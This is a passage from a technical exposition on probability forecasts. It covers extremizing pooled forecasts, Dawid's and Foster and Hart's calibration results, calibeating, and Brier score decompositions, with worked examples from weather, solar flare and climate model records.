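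A large push is riskier. Suppose again that both forecasters hold 30% of the information and say 70%. If their information overlaps by 50%, the correct forecast is 77%. A listener who leaves the pool at 70% adds 0.006 to the expected Brier score, while one who assumes no overlap and says 92% adds 0.020. Other scoring rules can penalize overshooting more heavily. The Brier score penalizes saying 92% when 70% is right exactly as much as the reverse, but under the logarithmic score the expected penalties are 0.20 for overshooting and 0.14 for undershooting.

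The amount of extremizing must therefore also be estimated, and a short record may not determine it well. Satopää and colleagues warn that methods that average first and then search for the best-performing correction can overfit the data used to choose it. Experience with numerical forecasts, such as those of economic growth, gives similar reason for caution. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review fifty years of research and find that equal weights often beat elaborate weighting schemes that should do better in theory, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation they discuss is that equal weights contain no estimation error because they do not have to be estimated.

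## Guarantees that need no model of the forecasters' information

The corrections for averaging in the previous section depend on a model of how forecasters' information overlaps, or on a past record that resembles the future. Game theorists and statisticians have also studied what a forecaster can achieve without either. They consider a sequence of days, each with a forecast and an outcome, and do not assume that rain has a probability. An opponent may choose the outcomes to make the forecaster look as bad as possible. Anything a forecaster can guarantee against this opponent also holds for real weather.

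### Dawid's theorem

In 1982 Dawid proved that coherent Bayesians expect to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian is someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them as evidence arrives. If such a person forecasts a 30% chance of rain on certain days, then by their own probabilities the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and 0.3 has an expected value of zero on each of those days, whatever happened before. They therefore expect the differences to average out over many days, and are sure that it will rain on about 30% of those days in the long run.

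The argument requires the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that Bayesians who know all the earlier outcomes always expect to be calibrated, but those without this feedback may not. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and someone must forecast 100 tosses in advance. They should give heads a 50% chance each time, yet they know that heads will come up on every toss or on none. If they could watch the tosses, they would say 50% for the first toss and 0% or 100% for the rest.

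Dawid's theorem is about what Bayesians believe, and they can be wrong. Their forecasts follow from past outcomes by a fixed rule, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next forecast. Oakes (1985) used this to show that any such rule can fail on calibration. For example, the opponent can set the chance of rain 50 points above every forecast of 50% or less, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 20%. Bayesians are certain in advance that this won't happen to them, so they cannot allow for their own miscalibration. Dawid wrote that his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence.

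### Calibration without knowledge

An even simpler opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains every time the forecast is 40% and never when it is 60%, so every forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent, called Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomize, but a forecaster who randomizes can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does and however little the forecaster knows about it. Nature may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but not today's random draw. If today's forecast leaks before Nature decides, Nature can again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and the guarantee fails, as Foster and Hart point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall,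 and Nash Dynamics* (2022).

One proof, which Sergiu Hart found in 1995, uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the opponent had to reveal their whole strategy first, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10% and be nearly calibrated over a long game. The minimax theorem implies that some randomized forecasting method guarantees the same result against every opponent, even if the forecaster can't see the opponent's strategy. Foster (1999) listed several other proofs in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* and added one based on David Blackwell's work on games.

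The minimax proof doesn't provide a method, but simple ones exist. Foster and Hart use one that randomizes only between neighbouring numbers. Suppose the forecasts are multiples of 10%, and it has rained on 45% of the days at 40% and on 42% of the days at 50%. It has therefore rained 5 percentage points too often in the 40% group and 8 points too rarely in the 50% group. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 8/13 and 50% with probability 5/13. Rain today would increase the error if the forecast were 40% and reduce it if the forecast were 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. These probabilities make the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the opponent does.

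Unless some group is exactly right, the forecaster can always find such a pair of neighbours. The 0% group cannot have had too little rain and the 100% group cannot have had too much, so the error must change sign somewhere between them. After *t* days the expected reliability term is at most

0.0025 + 11 × (ln *t* + 1)/*t*

where 11 is the number of possible forecasts and 0.0025 is the cost of rounding. After 10,000 days the limit is 0.014. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that in general the calibration error of randomizing forecasters cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts. Halving the error therefore takes a record four times as long.

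### Testing for expertise

Someone could use this method in a country they have never visited and eventually be as well calibrated as the local meteorologists. Foster and Hart therefore conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise, and recommend the Brier score.

No method can guarantee a low Brier score. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, everyone's score is at least 0.25 in the long run. If the weather has patterns, forecasters who recognize them can do better. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, rain very probably lasts exactly two days. After a dry day and then a wet one, the chance of rain is 90%, and after a dry day and two wet ones it is 10%. A forecaster who knows this can sort such days into two groups, each with an outcome variance of only 0.09. The randomizing method would make the forecaster calibrated, but it would ignore this knowledge.

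### Calibeating

Recalibrating forecasts after the fact removes their calibration error without losing any of the forecaster's sorting. Foster and Hart show how to achieve nearly the same improvement while the forecasts are still arriving, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old Brier score by nearly the old calibration error.

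In the example below, the forecaster says 90% on six days, three of them rainy, and 20% on four days, all dry. The first time the forecaster gives a number, there is no record for it, so the new forecast is 50%.

| Day | Forecaster says | Outcome | New forecast | Forecaster's penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Rain | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20% | Dry | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
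| 3 | 90% | Dry | 100% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20% | Dry | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | Rain | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 90% | Dry | 67% | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 20% | Dry | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 8 | 90% | Rain | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 20% | Dry | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | Dry | 60% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.262, of which 0.15 is refinement and 0.112 is reliability. The new forecasts score 0.280, which is worse, because ten days are not enough to learn how often the event occurs when the forecaster says 90% or 20%. If the same ten days repeat, the forecaster's score stays at 0.262, while the new forecasts' score falls to 0.224 after 20 days and 0.152 after 1,000.

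The proof of the guarantee compares the new penalties with the old refinement score one day at a time. Take the *n*th day on which the forecaster gives a particular number, and let *m* be the frequency of rain on the earlier days in that group. The new forecast is *m*, so its penalty is (*y* − *m*)². Adding this day to the group raises the sum of squared gaps between the group's outcomes and their own average by (1 − 1/*n*)(*y* − *m*)². The refinement score is the total of these sums divided by the number of days. The new forecast therefore costs at most 1/*n* more than the day adds to that total. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is at most ln *n* + 1, the excess over the refinement score after *t* days is at most

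*k* × (ln *t* + 1)/*t*

where *k* is the number of different forecasts. Including one imaginary half-rainy day in each group's record reduces this limit to a quarter, and Foster and Hart prove that no method can guarantee much less.

The proof holds even if the frequencies never settle down and an opponent chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes. However, the guarantee is only as good as the refinement score of the whole record. If the days a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain are mostly wet one year and mostly dry the next, the refinement score is poor, and so is the guaranteed score.

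The new forecasts may be miscalibrated, since past frequencies such as 67% and 60% can keep changing without ever repeating. Foster and Hart fix this by running the randomizing method separately on the days when the old forecast was 90%, the days when it was 20%, and so on. The result is calibrated and, apart from rounding, matches the old refinement score in the long run. This takes more data, because the limit on the excess is multiplied by the number of values the new forecast can take.

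### Several forecasters at once

The same method works for several forecasters if each combination of their reports is treated as a group. The new forecast is the frequency of rain on earlier days with exactly the same combination. In the long run it scores at least as well as every forecaster would after recalibration, and it also uses information that the reports provide only in combination. DeGroot's two experts each say only 25% or 75%, but their reports together determine the outcome. The method has to guess the first time each of the four combinations appears and is right every time after that, so its score after 100 occasions is at most 0.01, compared with 0.1875 for each expert alone.

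The drawback is the number of combinations. The table shows how long a record must be, using the improved limit and forecasts in multiples of 10%, before the method is certain to come within 0.01 of the joint refinement score.

| Forecasters | Possible combinations | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | about 2,400 |
| 2 | 121 | about 35,000 |
| 3 | 1,331 | about 470,000 |
| 5 | 161,051 | about 77 million |

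With one forecast a day, 35,000 forecasts take about 95 years. These are worst-case figures, and combinations that never occur don't add to the number needed. Another method needs fewer forecasts. It recalibrates each forecaster separately, then weights the results by regression, updating the weights every day. Its limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters. However, it guarantees only a score as good as the best single forecaster's refinement score, so it can fail to use information that the reports reveal only in combination.

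### Other proper scores

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask which of these guarantees hold for other proper scoring rules. The calibration guarantee holds for every bounded rule, meaning one whose penalties have an upper limit. Under such a rule, the extra penalty for stating *p* when the frequency is *f* is at most a constant times the gap between *p* and *f*, so it shrinks to zero as the gap does. The guarantee does not cover the logarithmic score, which is infinite if it rains even once after a forecast of 0%.

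Every decision problem with limited gains and losses corresponds to a bounded proper rule, so the result also applies to decisions. In the long run, people who act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true could not do better by following any other fixed rule for turning those forecasts into actions. Economists call this having no regret. Therefore, even people who trust the forecasts of a randomizer who knows nothing about the weather do at least as well as if they had taken the same action every day.

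Calibeating does not carry over as easily to other proper scoring rules. In Foster and Hart's ten-day counterexample, the old forecaster says 20% on five days, one of them rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of them rainy. The new forecasts are 100% on two rainy days, 0% on two dry days and 50% on the other six, three of which are rainy. Both sets are calibrated. The new forecasts have a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (lower is better), but a worse score under the spherical rule, another bounded proper rule, 0.1757 against 0.1754. The gap is tiny, but it persists if the ten days repeat forever.

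The new forecasts lose because they discard some of what the old forecaster knew. It never rains on the three days when the old forecast is 20% and the new one is 50%, and it always rains on the three days when the old forecast is 80% and the new one is 50%. A listener who heard both forecasts would know the outcome on all ten days. Foster and Hart solve this with "complete calibeating", which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within each combination of old and new forecasts. Running the randomizing method separately for each value of the old forecast achieves this, and the guarantee then holds under every bounded proper scoring rule. In the long run, a listener who has the new forecasts gains nothing from also hearing the old ones, whatever decision they face.

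The simpler method of quoting past frequencies works for all proper rules whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast, including the Brier and spherical scores. It can fail when a small change in the forecast reverses a decision. Suppose it rains every second day, starting with a dry day, and the old forecaster always gives the same number. If the initial guess is 50%, the method forecasts 50% before each dry day and less than 50% before each rainy one. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% therefore makes the wrong choice every day, while carrying it every day, or never, would be wrong only half the time.

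### Calibrated reports without outcomes

All these methods learn from outcomes. Guo and colleagues ask what a decision-maker can guarantee from the reports alone, knowing only that each expert is calibrated. Sometimes the reports are enough to determine the outcome on particular days. In the 90-day example from the previous section, expert 2 says 2/3 only on days 1–30, so it must rain on 20 of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 only on days 1–60, so it must also rain on exactly 20 of those days. Days 31–60 must therefore all be dry.

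Usually the reports are consistent with several possible frequencies of rain. Guo and colleagues propose choosing the actions whose payoff is highest in the worst case among all the frequencies consistent with calibration, which can be found by linear programming. With perfectly calibrated experts, this "robust" payoff is never lower than the payoff from following the best single expert, because following one expert is always an option and calibration determines its average payoff.

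One of their examples, restated in terms of weather, shows how much can remain unknown. Each day a stallholder sells either umbrellas, which earn 3 if it rains, or sunglasses, which earn 1 if it stays dry. Umbrellas are the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25%. It rains on half of all days.

| Expert 1 says | Expert 2 says | Share of days | Chance of rain if the experts' evidence is independent | Range consistent with calibration |
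|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 26% | 9% | 0–27% |
| 33% | 75% | 24% | 60% | 40–70% |
| 67% | 17% | 17% | 29% | 0–43% |
| 67% | 75% | 33% | 86% | 79–100% |

A stallholder who knows that the experts' evidence is independent, given the weather, sells umbrellas except when the reports are 33% and 17%, and earns 5/3 a day, or about 1.67. One who knows only that the experts are calibrated can't tell whether umbrellas are the better choice when the reports are 67% and 17%. The robust payoff with calibration alone is 23/14, or about 1.64. Following only expert 2 earns exactly the same, so expert 1's report adds nothing to this payoff. Knowing how the experts' information is related is worth about 0.02 a day in this example.

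The guarantee also weakens quickly if the experts are imperfectly calibrated. If the observed frequencies can differ from the forecasts by up to 5 points, Guo and colleagues' bound allows the robust payoff to fall short of the best single expert's by as much as 0.6 a day, more than a third of what the stallholder earns.

To find the robust actions, the stallholder must know how often each pair of reports occurs. If the pairs come from a fixed distribution, the stallholder can estimate these frequencies from past reports, and the average daily shortfall from the robust payoff shrinks towards zero. Without that assumption, no method can guarantee this. Suppose both experts say 50% for the first 30 of 90 days. On each of the remaining 60 days, one expert says 50% and the other says 0% in one possible future and 100% in another. The experts swap roles after 30 of those days. In the future with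 0%, the last 60 days are all dry. Each expert says 50% on 60 days in total, and calibration requires half of those to be wet, so it must have rained on all of the first 30 days. In the future with 100%, the same reasoning shows that the first 30 days were all dry. The stallholder has to choose what to sell on the first 30 days before learning which future it is.

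## Records of weather forecasts

Weather services have published probability forecasts for decades and soon learn the outcomes, so their records are a natural test of the theory. An analyst can calculate the Brier score exactly from a record, but splitting it into reliability and resolution requires grouping the forecasts, and both terms depend on the grouping. Both also tend to be larger in a short record than in a long one.

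### How the choice of bins changes the terms

Suppose a forecaster never gives the same number twice, and the record covers only eight days.

| Forecast | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dry | Dry | Rain | Dry | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain |

The Brier score is 0.195. It rains on three of the eight days, so the uncertainty term is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234. The next table splits the score in three ways. Each bin's stated probability is the average of its forecasts, and a forecast on a boundary goes into the lower bin.

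| Grouping | Reliability | Resolution | Reliability − resolution + uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups of one day | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.195 |
| Five bins, each 20 points wide | 0.131 | 0.151 | 0.214 |
| Two bins, each 50 points wide | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.185 |

With two bins the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated. With five, the same forecasts have a reliability term about 75 times as large.

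The last column should equal the Brier score, but with bins it doesn't. Murphy's proof treats the stated probability as constant within each group, and a bin that holds 5%, 10% and 20% breaks that condition. As Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed, binned forecasts need two more terms. Let *V* be the average variance of the forecasts within bins, and *C* the average covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins. Then

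Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + *V* − 2*C*

With five bins, *V* is 0.002 and 2*C* is 0.021, mostly because the one rainy day in the lowest bin had that bin's highest forecast. The three usual terms leave out *V* and 2*C*, so they overstate the score by 0.019. With two bins, *V* is 0.016 and 2*C* is 0.006, so the usual terms understate the score by 0.010.

Stephenson and colleagues measured how grouping forecasts into bins affects the decomposition of the Brier score, using real forecasts of whether the sea surface along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. They combined seven climate models into one probability for each of 56 places and 88 starting dates, giving 4,928 forecasts. The Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. With only a few bins, the three usual terms of the decomposition added up to as much as 25% more than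 the actual score. The discrepancy shrank as the bins became narrower.

Researchers disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution because relabelling the forecasts one for one cannot easily remove them. The resulting "generalized resolution" changes much less with the width of the bins. Siegert defines reliability as the difference between the scores of the issued and the recalibrated forecasts, which makes the extra terms part of reliability. Two analysts can therefore report different reliability and resolution for the same record and the same bins.

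The gap between generalized and ordinary resolution is also the loss to people who receive only the binned forecasts. In 2007 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was issuing seasonal temperature probabilities in seven categories of unequal width, the highest from 70% to 100%. Someone who sees only that category cannot tell a forecast of 71% from one of 99%.

### Why short records exaggerate both terms

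Suppose that in the long run it rains on a fraction π of the days with a certain forecast, and the record contains *n* of those days. The observed frequency *f* varies around π by chance, with variance π(1 − π)/*n*. The average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and *f* is therefore

(*p* − π)² + π(1 − π)/*n*

The second part is positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The reliability term weights each group by its share of the record, *n*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of forecasts, so the *n* cancels and each group adds π(1 − π)/*N*, whatever its size. The exaggeration therefore grows with the number of groups.

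Resolution also grows, because chance moves the observed frequencies away from the base rate. The increase is smaller by *b*(1 − *b*)/*N*, where *b* is the long-run base rate, because the base rate observed in the record shifts with those frequencies. If a forecaster picks a multiple of 10% at random each day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, the true resolution is zero. In a record of 100 days that includes all eleven forecasts, the expected resolution is 10 × 0.21/100 = 0.021, a tenth of the uncertainty term.

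*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) shows the size of this bias in a simulation where the true values are known. The chance of the event was 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster stated the true probability, except when it was 55%, when the forecast was 100%. The true reliability term is 0.034 and the true resolution term is 0.029, so this forecaster does slightly worse than one who always states the base rate. Over 100 simulated records of 250 forecasts each, both terms came out 0.003 too high on average. The formulas above predict an excess of 0.004 for reliability and 0.0035 for resolution, and the differences from the simulated values are small enough to be due to chance.

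The variation between records was larger than this bias. The reliability term had a standard deviation of 0.012, so a single record of 250 forecasts could easily give any value from 0.01 to 0.06. The resolution term had a standard deviation of 0.008. In many records, the forecaster would have scored better than the base rate.

An analyst can subtract an estimate of the bias. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) replaces the unknown π(1 − π) in each group with *f*(1 − *f*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), the usual unbiased estimate of a variance. In Siegert's simulation, this correction reduced the average error to −0.001 for reliability and −0.0003 for resolution. The corrected terms can be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely free of bias.

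They add that the usual estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. If rain always follows one forecast and never follows another, π(1 − π) is zero in both groups, so chance adds nothing to the gaps between them. Only the −*b*(1 − *b*)/*N* term remains, and the estimate is slightly too low. Real weather forecasts are rarely that good, so the estimate is usually too high.

The correction matters most when the forecaster is nearly calibrated. Siegert also fitted a simple model to daily maximum temperatures in Dresden from the 1980s. The model predicts tomorrow's departure from the seasonal norm from today's. For each day of the 1990s, it then forecast the chance that the next day would be more than 5 °C warmer than normal. With ten bins, the reliability term was 0.0009 before the correction and 0.0004 after it, so over half of the apparent miscalibration was due to chance. Resolution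 barely changed, from 0.0542 to 0.0537. The uncertainty term was 0.141, so forecasts based on the previous day's temperature alone removed more than a third of it.

The same bias makes the usual split overestimate how good a score recalibration could reach, as Bröcker showed in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011). The recalibrated labels are the frequencies on the same days that the analyst then scores, so they fit those days better than any label could fit new ones. For a group of *n* days, the average penalty in the record is π(1 − π)(1 − 1/*n*), while the expected penalty for the best possible label is π(1 − π). If the labels from the record are applied to new days, the expected penalty rises to π(1 − π)(1 + 1/*n*), because the labels themselves contain errors. In Siegert's simulated records, the recalibrated score looks about 0.004 better than the best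 possible, and the same labels would score about 0.004 worse than the best possible on new forecasts.

### Letting the record choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, remove the analyst's choice of bins. They assume only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event, and find the bins with an old procedure called pool-adjacent-violators. The procedure sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and puts each in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher frequency of rain than the next bin up, the two merge, and the frequency is recalculated for the merged bin. It stops when the frequency never falls from one bin to the next.

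On the eight days, the outcomes in order of forecast are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The rainy day at 20% comes before a dry day at 30%, so they merge with a frequency of 1/2. That is higher than the frequency of 0 at 40%, so all three merge with a frequency of 1/3. The rainy day at 60% and the dry day at 70% merge with a frequency of 1/2. The recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 50%, 50% and 100%, and they score 0.146. The reliability term is the difference between this score and the original 0.195, which is 0.049. The resolution term is the difference between this score and the uncertainty term of 0.234, which is 0.089. Before rounding, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the Brier score exactly.

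Dimitriadis and colleagues call the method CORP and prove that neither term can be negative. On the record itself, no other relabelling that keeps the order of the forecasts scores better than CORP's under any proper rule. In their simulations, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed bins or bins with equal numbers of forecasts, except when the forecasts had almost no relation to the outcome. In that case, a very small number of wide bins did slightly better.

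The method's assumption makes it stable but can also hide resolution. Yates's market analyst uses even and odd multiples of 10% to sort the occasions perfectly, but CORP would merge most of the analyst's groups and find little resolution. CORP is also fitted to the days it scores, so Bröcker's warning applies, and the 0.049 for the eight days could be entirely due to chance.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tried the method on next-day rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. One forecast came from the European Centre's ensemble, which runs a weather model 52 times with small variations and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability. Another was a statistical correction of that ensemble. A climatology forecast used past rainfall, and a statistical model used data without any weather model. With only 92 days of forecasts, the number of bins matters a great deal. Calibration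 plots of the corrected ensemble looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven bins.

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

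The uncertainty term was 0.244, so the ensemble did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate, because it was poorly calibrated. When between 9 and 20 of the 52 runs had rain (17% to 38%), it rained on 12.5% of days, and when between 21 and 42 did (40% to 81%), it rained on 48%. The ensemble had higher resolution than the climatology, but the climatology had a much better Brier score. Only the statistical model was better than the ensemble in both respects.

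How much of this would hold over a longer record is uncertain. Under this method, a forecaster with no skill who never repeated a number would show an average resolution of about 0.011 over 92 such days. The difference of 0.002 between the climatology and the corrected ensemble is not meaningful. The ensemble's reliability term of 0.066 is too large to be this kind of chance effect.

### Records that mix places

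Analysts often lengthen a record by pooling several places, and resolution then includes credit for knowing how their climates differ. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a desert town and 50% of days in a coastal one, and the record covers 100 days in each. A forecaster who knows only the two climates forecasts 10% every day in the desert and 50% every day on the coast. The pooled base rate is 30%, the uncertainty term is 0.21, and the forecaster's resolution is 0.04, for a skill of 19%. In either town alone, the same forecasts have zero resolution.

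The excess of 0.04 is the variance of the two base rates. By the law of total variance, the pooled uncertainty term equals the average of the local terms, 0.09 and 0.25, plus that variance. A forecaster who is calibrated in both towns therefore has 0.04 more resolution in the pooled record than in the towns separately. Two such forecasters gain the same amount on the same occasions, so the difference between their scores remains valid, but their skill relative to the base rate does not.

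Pooling can also hide miscalibration. Someone who says 30% every day in both towns is calibrated in the pooled record, with a reliability term of zero. But the forecasts are 20 points too high in the desert and 20 points too low on the coast, which gives a reliability term of 0.04 in each. Pooling wet and dry seasons has the same effect. Siegert advises comparing forecasts with whatever people would use without them, which for rain would be the local frequency for the time of year.

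Records that mix subjects as well as places raise further difficulties. In a forecasting tournament, some questions have yes-or-no answers, some have several unordered options, and some have options with a natural order. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the conventional ways of splitting the Brier score cannot handle these differences.

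### How well calibrated working forecasters are

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that weather forecasters can make such forecasts reliably.

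Later records are much larger. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an earlier analysis by Bickel and Kim of about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, issued for 42 places over 14 months between 2004 and 2006. Forecasts made less than three days ahead were relatively well calibrated, and longer-term ones were less so. If the forecasts were independent, the observed frequency of rain in a group containing just 1% of them would have a standard error of at most 1.2 percentage points. They are not independent, because there are nine or ten forecasts for each place and day, and the record covers only about 18,000 separate outcomes.

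Bickel and colleagues trace the miscalibration partly to policy. For example, The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50%. A record of published forecasts therefore reflects both what forecasters believe and what their organisation allows them to publish.

*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, by Wilks, shows that forecasts can have good resolution despite poor calibration. The Climate Prediction Center, a US government office, issues outlooks for temperature and rainfall months in advance. The years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than 1961 to 1990, the period that defined "normal", and the outlooks were much too cool and too dry. They had very little skill at any lead time under the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories such as below, near and above normal. The temperature outlooks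 still had substantial resolution, because they separated the warmer seasons from the cooler ones even though they underestimated how warm all of them would be. Wilks could see the shift in hindsight, but a forecaster correcting for it at the time would have had to judge whether the warmth would last.

Calibration and refinement varied separately among organisations that forecast solar flares, which can disturb radio communication on Earth. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) applied the CORP method to four organisations' daily forecasts, for 2016 and 2017, of whether a flare of class C1.0 or stronger would occur the next day. The uncertainty term was 0.211.

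| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts were almost as well calibrated as the American ones but had less than half their resolution. The Dublin forecasts had the worst Brier score of the four, but much of the shortfall came from miscalibration. After recalibration they would score 0.159, against 0.177 for the Korean ones. Under the logarithmic score, the Dublin forecasts beat the Korean ones even without recalibration, because the Korean agency was certain and wrong at least once, which makes its score infinite.

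### Rain at 29 American stations

These records cover individual forecasters. Ranjan and Gneiting, who proved that averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident, also tested pooling on real forecasts. They used forecasts of rain two days ahead at 29 weather stations in the United States, with a test period from July 2005 to March 2008. Each occasion had four forecasts, three of them statistical and one from the National Weather Service. The table compares the best of the four with their equally weighted average and with the beta-transformed pool, which takes a weighted average of the forecasts and then passes the result through a fitted curve.

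| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 0.0816 | 0.0011 | 0.0735 |
| Equal average of all four | 0.0800 | 0.0026 | 0.0770 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0770 | 0.0004 | 0.0777 |

Averaging improved the score by 0.0016. Resolution rose by 0.0035, so the four forecasts together separated wet days from dry ones better than the best of them did alone. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, also rose by 0.0015 and cancelled over 40% of that gain. The theorem predicts this pattern for members that are close to calibrated.

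The beta transform improved on the average by a further 0.0030. About three-quarters of this came from better calibration, which lowered the reliability term by 0.0022. The remaining 0.0007 or so came from resolution, probably because of the fitted weights, as in Ranjan and Gneiting's simulation. The pool improved on the best single forecast by 0.0046 in all, mostly because its resolution was 0.0042 higher. Its calibration was also better, by 0.0007.

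The terms do not add up exactly. The uncertainty term must be the same for all three forecasts, but the figures imply 0.1540 for the best single forecast and 0.1544 for the average. This difference is too large to come from rounding to four decimals and probably comes from within-bin terms like those of Stephenson and colleagues. It does not affect the main comparisons, but it is more than half the size of the gain in resolution from the average to the beta pool, so that gain is the least certain figure here.

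Chance is a smaller concern here than at Niamey. If every station contributed one forecast a day, the record would contain about 29,000 forecasts, and with eleven bins the upward bias in the reliability term would be below 0.0001. Weather is similar at neighbouring stations and on consecutive days, so the record is equivalent to fewer independent forecasts. Even with a tenth as many, the bias would stay below 0.001, less than half the 0.0022 by which the beta transform reduced the term.

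An uncertainty term of about 0.154 corresponds to rain on roughly 19% of occasions. Relative to that base rate, the best single forecast has a skill of 47%, the average 48% and the beta pool 50%. These figures overstate what the forecasters knew about particular days, because they include any gain from knowing that some stations and seasons are wetter than others. The improvements are modest but not trivial, since a gain of 0.0046 is what a calibrated forecaster would get by correcting errors of typically about 7 percentage points.

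### Pools of climate models

Averaging made the rain forecasts less calibrated because the members were already close to calibrated. Climate models that predict a season ahead are often overconfident instead. Each model's runs resemble each other more than they resemble the weather that follows, so the share of runs with a warm summer is too near 0% or 100%. Pooling the models can correct this.

Suppose two models each make 200 forecasts of an event with a base rate of 50%, always giving it a probability of either 10% or 90%. Both give 90% on 70 occasions, and the event happens on 56 of them. Both give 10% on another 70, and it happens on 14. Their forecasts differ on the remaining 60, and the event happens half the time, whichever model gives 90%.

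| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0.242 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| Equal average | 0.194 | 0.007 | 0.063 |

Each model alone is overconfident, since the event happens only 71% of the time when the model forecasts 90%. The average is 90% only when both models forecast 90%, and the event then happens 80% of the time. Averaging improves the score by 0.048, of which 0.029 comes from better calibration and 0.019 from better resolution. Here averaging reduces the reliability term by four-fifths, whereas at the 29 stations it more than doubled that term.

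The seven models in the Pacific study by Stephenson and colleagues came from a European project called DEMETER, which meteorologists have also used to study why such pools do well. Hagedorn and colleagues examined this question in 2005, and Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller asked in 2008 how a pool that includes weaker models can beat its best member. Both groups attribute much of the gain to reduced overconfidence. Weigel and colleagues generated artificial ensembles with adjustable skill and overconfidence, and found that the pool beat the best model only when the models were overconfident. In that case, even adding a poor model could help.

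The finding that pooling helps only when the single models are overconfident depends on how the artificial models acquire their information. Forecasters B and D in the earlier examples are both calibrated, but their average still beats B when D knows something that B does not. The gain in resolution at the 29 stations, where the best single forecast had a reliability term of only 0.0011, also suggests that pooling can do more than correct overconfidence.

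If a pool beats its best member only because it is better calibrated, recalibrating that member from a long record would achieve the same improvement with less effort. In the two-model example, the plain average still scores better than the recalibrated single model, 0.194 against 0.206. Seasonal records are also short, like the 27 summers in Siegert's study, and recalibration from so few outcomes introduces errors that a plain average avoids.

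### What the records leave open

Pooling may improve resolution because the forecasters know different things, or because they know the same thing and make different random errors, which averaging cancels. The Brier terms do not separate these two sources. Extremizing suits the first case but can make the pooled forecast worse in the second. At the 29 stations, the beta transform learned its correction from past outcomes and would have found the right one in either case, so its success does not show why the forecasts differed.

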